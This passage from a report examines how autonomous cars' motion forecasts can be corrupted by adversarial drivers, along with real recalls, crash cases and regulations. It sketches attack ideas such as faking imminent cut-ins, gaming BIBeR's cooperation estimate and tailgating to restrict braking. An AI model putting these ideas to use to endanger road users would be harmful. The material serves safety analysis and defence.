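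Two papers from 2026 extend the guarantees. *When Environments Shift* (2026) adapts the margins to places where people move differently from those in the training data, again in simulation. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) treats a whole mission by a team of robots as a single data point, so its guarantee allows the errors of robots in the same mission to depend on one another. That would suit a line of traffic, where one car's mistake affects the next. But the robots cooperate, exchange data and have known limits on how strongly they affect each other, none of which is true of human drivers or adversaries.

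### A margin wide enough for an attack

Two cars centred in neighbouring urban lanes are only about two metres apart, so a planner that keeps more than two metres clear around every forecast can't drive beside another vehicle. A three-metre margin would cover only the average forecast shift in the camouflage tests, yet it would make the planner wrongly treat every car alongside as a threat. With a one-metre margin, C can drive normally, but an attack that hides a real cut-in can easily cause a forecast error larger than one metre.

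No margin avoids both errors, so the planner has to weigh them. Let $H_{\text{threat}}$ be the harm from reacting to a false threat and $H_{\text{gap}}$ the harm from trusting a false gap. Reacting causes less expected harm when the chance of a real conflict is above

$$p^* = \frac{H_{\text{threat}}}{H_{\text{threat}} + H_{\text{gap}}}$$

A vehicle close behind raises the threshold for braking, as in the earlier expected-cost example, because it makes a needless stop more harmful. But much of the harm from a rear-end crash, and nearly all the harm further back in traffic, falls on people outside C. A planner that counts only the risk to its own passengers will therefore set the threshold too low and brake too often.

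Carmakers already weigh false alarms against missed dangers in automatic emergency braking. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) explains that these systems brake so hard that a vehicle behind may hit the car. Carmakers therefore tune them to produce almost no false alarms, and accept that they will miss more real dangers.

### Ending the chain at the car behind

RSS makes D, the driver behind C, responsible for the gap between them. If D keeps the minimum distance and responds as required, D will stop in time even if C brakes for no reason at up to 8 m/s². If every driver further back does the same, the whole line stops without a crash. But at 90 km/h, a human driver who needs 1.2 seconds to respond would have to stay 86 metres back, and drivers in busy traffic may be only 20 metres apart.

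The RSS rules could have required C to help by speeding up when a vehicle approaches fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues decided against this because it can contradict the duty to brake for the vehicle ahead. Their proof also could no longer use the simple approach of considering one pair of vehicles at a time.

C can still help by braking gently when it has time. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a system that brakes earlier than an emergency braking system and increases the force gradually. A false alarm is then less likely to surprise the driver behind, so engineers can make the system more sensitive. *Vision Zero* estimates that the system would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but this is a company's estimate for its own proposal, not a test result.

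Gentle braking also gives C time to find out whether the forecast is true. Suppose C drives at 25 m/s and needs to slow to 20 m/s before A enters its lane. The table shows the braking C needs if it acts at once, if it first brakes at 1 m/s² for a second while watching A, and if it does nothing for that second.

| Time until A enters | Act at once | Brake gently for 1 s, then fully | Wait 1 s, then brake |
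|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.7 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² | 10 m/s² |

With three seconds available, C can start braking gently and will have lost only 1 m/s if A turns out to be staying in its lane. If C has only 1.5 seconds, it doesn't have time to start gently. An adversary would therefore prefer a false cut-in that seems about to happen. A check on physical limits wouldn't rule it out, because A can cover the two metres between the cars in 1.5 seconds with a sideways acceleration of only 1.8 m/s².

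C's planner can also consider the vehicles behind C when deciding how hard to brake. With 0.8-second headways, 1.2-second reaction times and maximum braking of 8 m/s², the braking recurrence implies that C can brake at no more than about 6.4 m/s² if D is to stop in time. To protect the fourth follower as well, C would have to stay just below 4 m/s². C usually can't detect vehicles that far back, but it can plan more cautiously in dense traffic.

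Such a limit should apply only to threats that appear only in a forecast. If it also applied to an obstacle that C's sensors have measured in its path, an accomplice could drive close behind C and stop it from braking hard enough. Keeping a longer gap to the vehicle ahead doesn't create this risk, and it lets C brake more gently in most emergencies, which also gives D more time.

### Planners that expect others to react

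So far, C has planned around A's forecast as if it were fixed. That works badly where drivers negotiate. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann et al., 2025) gives the example of merging into dense traffic. If the forecasts show no gap and can't change in response to C's plan, C stops and waits. The paper's system instead simulates how the surrounding drivers would respond to each path C might take.

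The opposite mistake is to expect too much cooperation. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He et al., 2021) illustrates both mistakes with a left turn across oncoming traffic. A planner with fixed forecasts waits outside the junction. A planner that assumes it controls everyone may turn and rely on the other driver to yield, which can lead to errors it can't recover from. The paper's planner edges into the junction, sees how the other driver responds, and then turns or waits. In simulated tests, it did much better than planners that couldn't make their later actions depend on what the other driver did.

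Game theory offers a more formal version, in which each driver chooses the best response to everyone else's likely choices. BIBeR, a planner that Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, describe, starts from ordinary forecasts with several possible paths per vehicle. It then repeatedly adjusts the weight $w$ of each path according to its reward $R$, which falls if the path collides with the likely paths of others:

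$$w^{\text{new}} = w\,e^{cR}$$

The number $c$ is BIBeR's confidence, between 0 and 1, that this vehicle responds to others. If one of A's paths would hit C and has a reward of −1, a confidence of 1 cuts that path's weight to 37% of its original value, and a confidence of 0.1 cuts it to 90%. BIBeR calculates $c$ by comparing how well the adjusted paths and the original forecast fit A's recent motion. On a benchmark of difficult lane changes, BIBeR scored 11% higher than the best earlier planners.

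An adversary could also exploit this formula. BIBeR lowers the estimated probability of a crash because a sensible driver would avoid it. An adversary could drive cooperatively until $c$ is high and then refuse to make room. They would have to be willing to risk a crash, but would not need to craft a trajectory or know anything about the model. When confidence is low, BIBeR falls back on the original forecast, which the adversary may have corrupted by other means.

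*Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) calculates how wrong a car can be about other drivers' goals before its chosen action stops being the best one. In the simplest case, if the car scores its chosen action 5 points above the next best, an error of up to 2.5 points in each score can't change the choice. This guarantee is useful when other drivers are merely more impatient than expected, but it gives little protection against an adversary who wants a collision, because such an adversary's goals can be arbitrarily far from the assumed ones.

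A planner that treats forecasts as fixed is probably easier to stop, while an interactive planner, which expects other vehicles to react, is probably easier to lure into a false gap. Stopping a car is less risky for the adversary, which doesn't have to be in the crash, but a false gap may be more dangerous for C. Interactive planners therefore have a greater need for a fallback that works even if nobody cooperates.

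### How cautious a car should be

One reason for caution is that an adversary can easily hide a real danger, as in the left-turn tests by Schumann and colleagues. A planner that relies on the corrupted forecast may react too late. Gaps and fallback plans can help even if C doesn't detect the attack, and they also help against ordinary forecasting errors, which are far more common. If all drivers kept the RSS distance, a needless stop would cause delay and discomfort but no crash, as long as nobody braked harder than the model allows for.

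The main weakness of this argument is that most drivers don't keep that distance. A cautious car among them brakes more often than they expect, which puts much of the risk on the people behind it. Even the designers of RSS warn that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic.

Long gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At 90 km/h, a lane of cars 4.5 metres long carries about 1,640 cars per hour with 50-metre gaps. It carries about 2,140 with gaps of 1.5 seconds, and about 990 with the 86-metre gaps that a slower human response would require. Other drivers may also move into a long gap, which makes it too short again and forces the cautious car to brake.

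These objections apply more strongly to some kinds of caution than to others. A long gap slows traffic slightly all the time, but it makes hard braking rarer and less severe. A planner that brakes hard for every possible cut-in gives the adversary the reaction it wants. It is probably better to keep long gaps, always have a fallback ready, and brake gently for a forecast threat until A's movement confirms it. C can then reserve full braking for dangers that it can measure or that leave no time to wait. An adversary can still trigger full braking by faking a danger that leaves no time to wait, but only if the false threat seems less than about two seconds away.

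## Real crashes, recalls and the safety rules that apply

Self-driving cars have hit other vehicles because of wrong forecasts even though nobody was trying to mislead them. Two US robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, have each recalled software for this reason and described what happened in filings with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### A bus that was slowing down

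On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco was behind a city bus with two sections joined by a flexible link when the bus pulled out from a stop into the car's lane. The car detected both sections at first, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front one. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting it.

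Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* puts the impact at about 10 mph (16 km/h) and reports minor damage and no injuries. The forecast had predicted a gap that did not exist, although the rear of the bus was in plain view. A safety filter that used only measured distances would probably have braked earlier.

Cruise had introduced the flaw in a January software release, ten weeks before the crash. The flaw affected 300 vehicles, and the company updated all of them within two days. Cruise also points out that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a driver and had no other crash of this kind. But that total includes miles driven before the January release, so it doesn't show how often the flawed version would crash.

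### Two cars and one tow truck

The Waymo crashes happened in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

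Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the risk to a wrong forecast of the towed vehicle's motion, but it doesn't describe the path the software predicted. Vehicles normally travel in the direction they point, and a towed vehicle normally follows the one pulling it. The towed pickup did neither, which probably explains why software trained on ordinary traffic mispredicted its motion.

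The two crashes were a common-cause failure, in which several machines fail separately because of one shared flaw, rather than a cascade. The second car had the same software as the first and met the same unusual pickup, so it would presumably have crashed even if the first car had been elsewhere. Nothing in the filing suggests that the second car was reacting to the first, or that the first impact changed how the pickup moved.

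Shared software makes such failures much more likely to repeat. Let $p$ be the chance that the first car misjudges a scene, and $q$ the chance that the second does so if the first has. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p\,q$$

Suppose $p$ is one in 1,000. If the two cars' errors were independent, $q$ would also be one in 1,000, and both would fail in one scene in a million. With identical software and nearly identical views, $q$ may be close to 1, so both would fail in almost one scene in 1,000. Different software would reduce $q$, but not all the way to $p$, because some scenes are difficult for any model.

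An adversary could exploit this, because a crafted trajectory that misleads one car may also mislead others with the same software. But misleading several cars isn't always worse for traffic than misleading one. If C and the car behind it both brake for the same false forecast, the second car loses no time reacting to C. With a headway of 0.8 seconds at 90 km/h, it could avoid C by braking at 3.2 m/s², instead of the 4.6 m/s² it would need after a reaction time of 1.2 seconds. A human driver further back would still need time to react.

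Shared software also lets a company fix every car with one update. All 444 vehicles in the Waymo recall had the flaw. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the company began installing the fix nine days after the crashes and finished on 12 January 2024. No software update could have arrived in the minutes between the two crashes, but a message warning nearby cars away from the tow truck might have prevented the second one.

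### The Bay Bridge pile-up

In the Cruise and Waymo crashes, the car hit the vehicle whose movement it had forecast wrongly, and the filings report no further crashes behind it. A pile-up on San Francisco's Bay Bridge on 24 November 2022 shows how one car slowing suddenly can affect the vehicles behind it, but the original cause is unclear.

The Intercept (2023) published surveillance footage in which a Tesla Model S moves into the far-left lane and brakes abruptly. Eight vehicles crashed and nine people were injured, including a two-year-old child. Accounts of the police report differ on how much the Tesla slowed. The Intercept quotes it as "slowing to a stop", but according to a local news report quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla In Full-Self Driving Mode Caused 8 Car Pile-Up On Bay Bridge* (2022), it slowed from about 55 mph to 20 mph (89 to 32 km/h).

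Even the milder version would have been dangerous. A driver still travelling at 55 mph would approach a car doing 20 mph at almost 16 m/s. If the Tesla had already slowed, a driver who reacted in 1.2 seconds and braked at 6 m/s² would need a gap of about 39 metres to avoid hitting it. A car that has just changed lanes often has less space than that behind it.

The Tesla's driver told police that the car was in "Full Self-Driving" mode and that the system had malfunctioned (Claims Journal, 2022). Despite its name, the system required the driver to supervise it at all times. NHTSA data released in January 2023 confirmed that driver-assistance software was engaged. MarkLines' *U.S. NHTSA finds Tesla FSD triggered 8-car pileup in San Francisco tunnel* overstates this finding. NHTSA counts software as "engaged" if it was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, so the data don't show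 whether the software braked, or why.

The car may have slowed because of a false forecast, because it detected an obstacle that wasn't there, or because of something the driver did. The pile-up is therefore good evidence that one car slowing abruptly can lead to crashes among several others, but it isn't evidence that a wrong forecast has ever caused such a pile-up.

### Investigations in 2026

The role of forecasts is also unclear in more recent cases. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). A car can hit a stopped vehicle because it forecasts that the vehicle will move, because it never detects the vehicle, or because its driver relies on the system too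 much.

Self-driving cars can also cause trouble without hitting anything. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of their cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

None of the crashes described here is known to have involved a deliberately corrupted forecast. That is weak evidence about how often such attacks happen, because public crash data would rarely reveal one. Companies must keep certain details in their crash reports up to date, such as the car's movement before the crash and the damage, but the forecast the car was using isn't one of them. A company could describe a false forecast in the report's written narrative, but it may ask NHTSA to keep that part confidential. An investigator would probably need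 the car's sensor records to tell whether another vehicle had driven a crafted trajectory.

### Who has to report a crash further back

US reporting rules cover crashes that a car contributes to without touching anyone. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a car is "involved" in a crash if its steering, braking or acceleration contributes to another vehicle's impact, or if someone alleges that it did. The order, in effect from June 2025 until April 2028, applies to driverless systems and to "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

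Whether a company must report a crash depends on the type of system and on the harm. Suppose C brakes because of a false forecast and no vehicle touches C, but one car further back hits another. The table shows what C's manufacturer or operator must do in each case if it learns of the crash and no other reporting condition applies.

| Result further back | C is driverless | C has a Level 2 system |
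|---|---|---|
| $800 of damage | No report | No report |
| $5,000 of damage | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| A tow truck removes one of the cars | Report within five days | No report |
| An airbag opens | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Someone goes to hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |

If a crash causes $1,000 or less in damage, the operator of a driverless car has to report it only if the car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. This excludes minor crashes that C causes without contact. The order also excludes near misses, because a crash requires a physical impact. If three drivers swerve around C and nobody hits anything, the operator doesn't have to report it, even if the swerves were unsafe. NHTSA can still investigate such events if it hears about them another way.

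A company only has to report a crash it knows about, and this condition may matter more than any of these limits. The order counts media reports, claims and lawsuits as notice, as well as the company's own data. But C may have driven on before the fourth car behind it crashed, and the people in that crash may not know that C's braking started the chain. If all the cars behind C have human drivers and no driver-assistance system, nobody else has to report the crash under this order.

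Under the RSS model, the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe gap. But reporting under NHTSA's order depends on whether C's behaviour contributed to the crash, not on who was to blame, so C's company may have to report a crash for which another driver is legally at fault. A company that doesn't report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

A wrong forecast can also lead to a recall. Waymo stated in its filing that incorrectly predicting another vehicle's motion may increase the risk of a collision, and Cruise described the risk similarly in its own. Both companies describe their recalls as voluntary, though Waymo discussed the crashes with NHTSA several times before filing, so neither case shows whether NHTSA could force a recall over a braking error that endangers only the vehicles behind.

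### Attacks that fall between two standards

Separate rules cover deliberate attacks and ordinary design weaknesses. UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, covers attacks. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system and must assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle it wants approved. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard published in 2021, describes how to do this work, from analysing threats during design to responding to new ones after sale.

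ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken and nobody has attacked the car, but the system can't handle the situation. The Cruise and Waymo crashes fit this description well. Other rules cover cybersecurity threats.

False radio messages fall under Regulation 155, whose list of example threats includes forged messages between vehicles. A crafted trajectory is harder to classify because the car's sensors correctly record where the adversary's vehicle is, and the adversary hasn't broken into the car or sent it false data. A security team might treat the false forecast as a weakness in the model, while the team responsible for ISO 21448 might treat it as an attack. Neither team will test for the problem if each assumes it is the other's responsibility.

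The two approaches also treat rare events differently. Cruise concluded from extensive simulations that similar crashes were extremely unlikely, because its crash had required a particular combination of positions, speed and timing. Waymo called its own scenario exceptionally rare. That reasoning makes sense for accidents, but an adversary can look for a rare combination and recreate it. A manufacturer assessing crafted driving should therefore consider how easily someone could produce the dangerous motion, as well as how often it happens by chance.

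### The UN rules on automated driving

The first worldwide rules for automated driving leave much of this work to the manufacturer. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that the rules take effect in January 2027, but the two texts become binding in different ways.

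Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the relevant agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation has no common starting date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in a second agreement, including the United States, must decide how much of the text to adopt into its own law.

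Both texts require an automated car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reported this standard when the draft appeared. The manufacturer must present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and monitor its cars after sale. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* describe these duties as more important to the new rules than fixed pass-or-fail tests.

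The careful-driver standard could expose C's first mistake. If a careful human wouldn't brake hard for A's slight drift, C shouldn't either, whether the drift is accidental or deliberate. But the standard helps only if someone includes such a drift in the tests. The new rules follow the principles of Regulation 155 on manipulated inputs, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, so they probably don't settle who should test for crafted driving.

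The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. They require manufacturers to document that a system poses no unreasonable risk to its occupants or to other road users. "Other road users" could include a driver several cars behind C, but the phrase alone doesn't require manufacturers to simulate traffic that far back.

In July 2026, the US government was still developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

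### Approving one vehicle at a time

Regulation 185 covers the approval of individual vehicle types, but a cascade also depends on the surrounding vehicles. Approval tests can show whether C brakes without cause and whether D stops in time when the car ahead brakes. They can't show what happens further back unless they include more followers, since a braking chain may not cause a crash until it reaches the fourth follower.

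Testing every combination of vehicles isn't practical. With 20 approved types of vehicle, there are 160,000 possible lines of four, before counting human drivers, different gaps or new software versions. A regulator could instead require each manufacturer to simulate its car ahead of a standard line of followers with realistic reaction times. The manufacturer would run each simulation twice, once with a true forecast and once with a false one, and compare the results. It could include the comparison in its safety case, and wouldn't need access to competitors' software.

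Monitoring after sale can find some hazards that approval tests miss, but each company mainly sees data from its own cars. C's company may have a record of brief braking that hurt nobody in C, while D's company may have a record of a justified emergency stop. Only someone who combines both records with the crash further back can recognise the chain. NHTSA encourages companies to cite each other's report numbers when they know they are describing the same crash, but this doesn't help if one of them doesn't know the crash happened.

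The motoring federation FIA calls the new UN rules the start of an evolving framework rather than a final validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). The group that will revise them was due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its agenda, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes interactions with other road users, safety of the intended functionality and end-to-end systems. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029, according to a separate GlobalAutoRegs entry.
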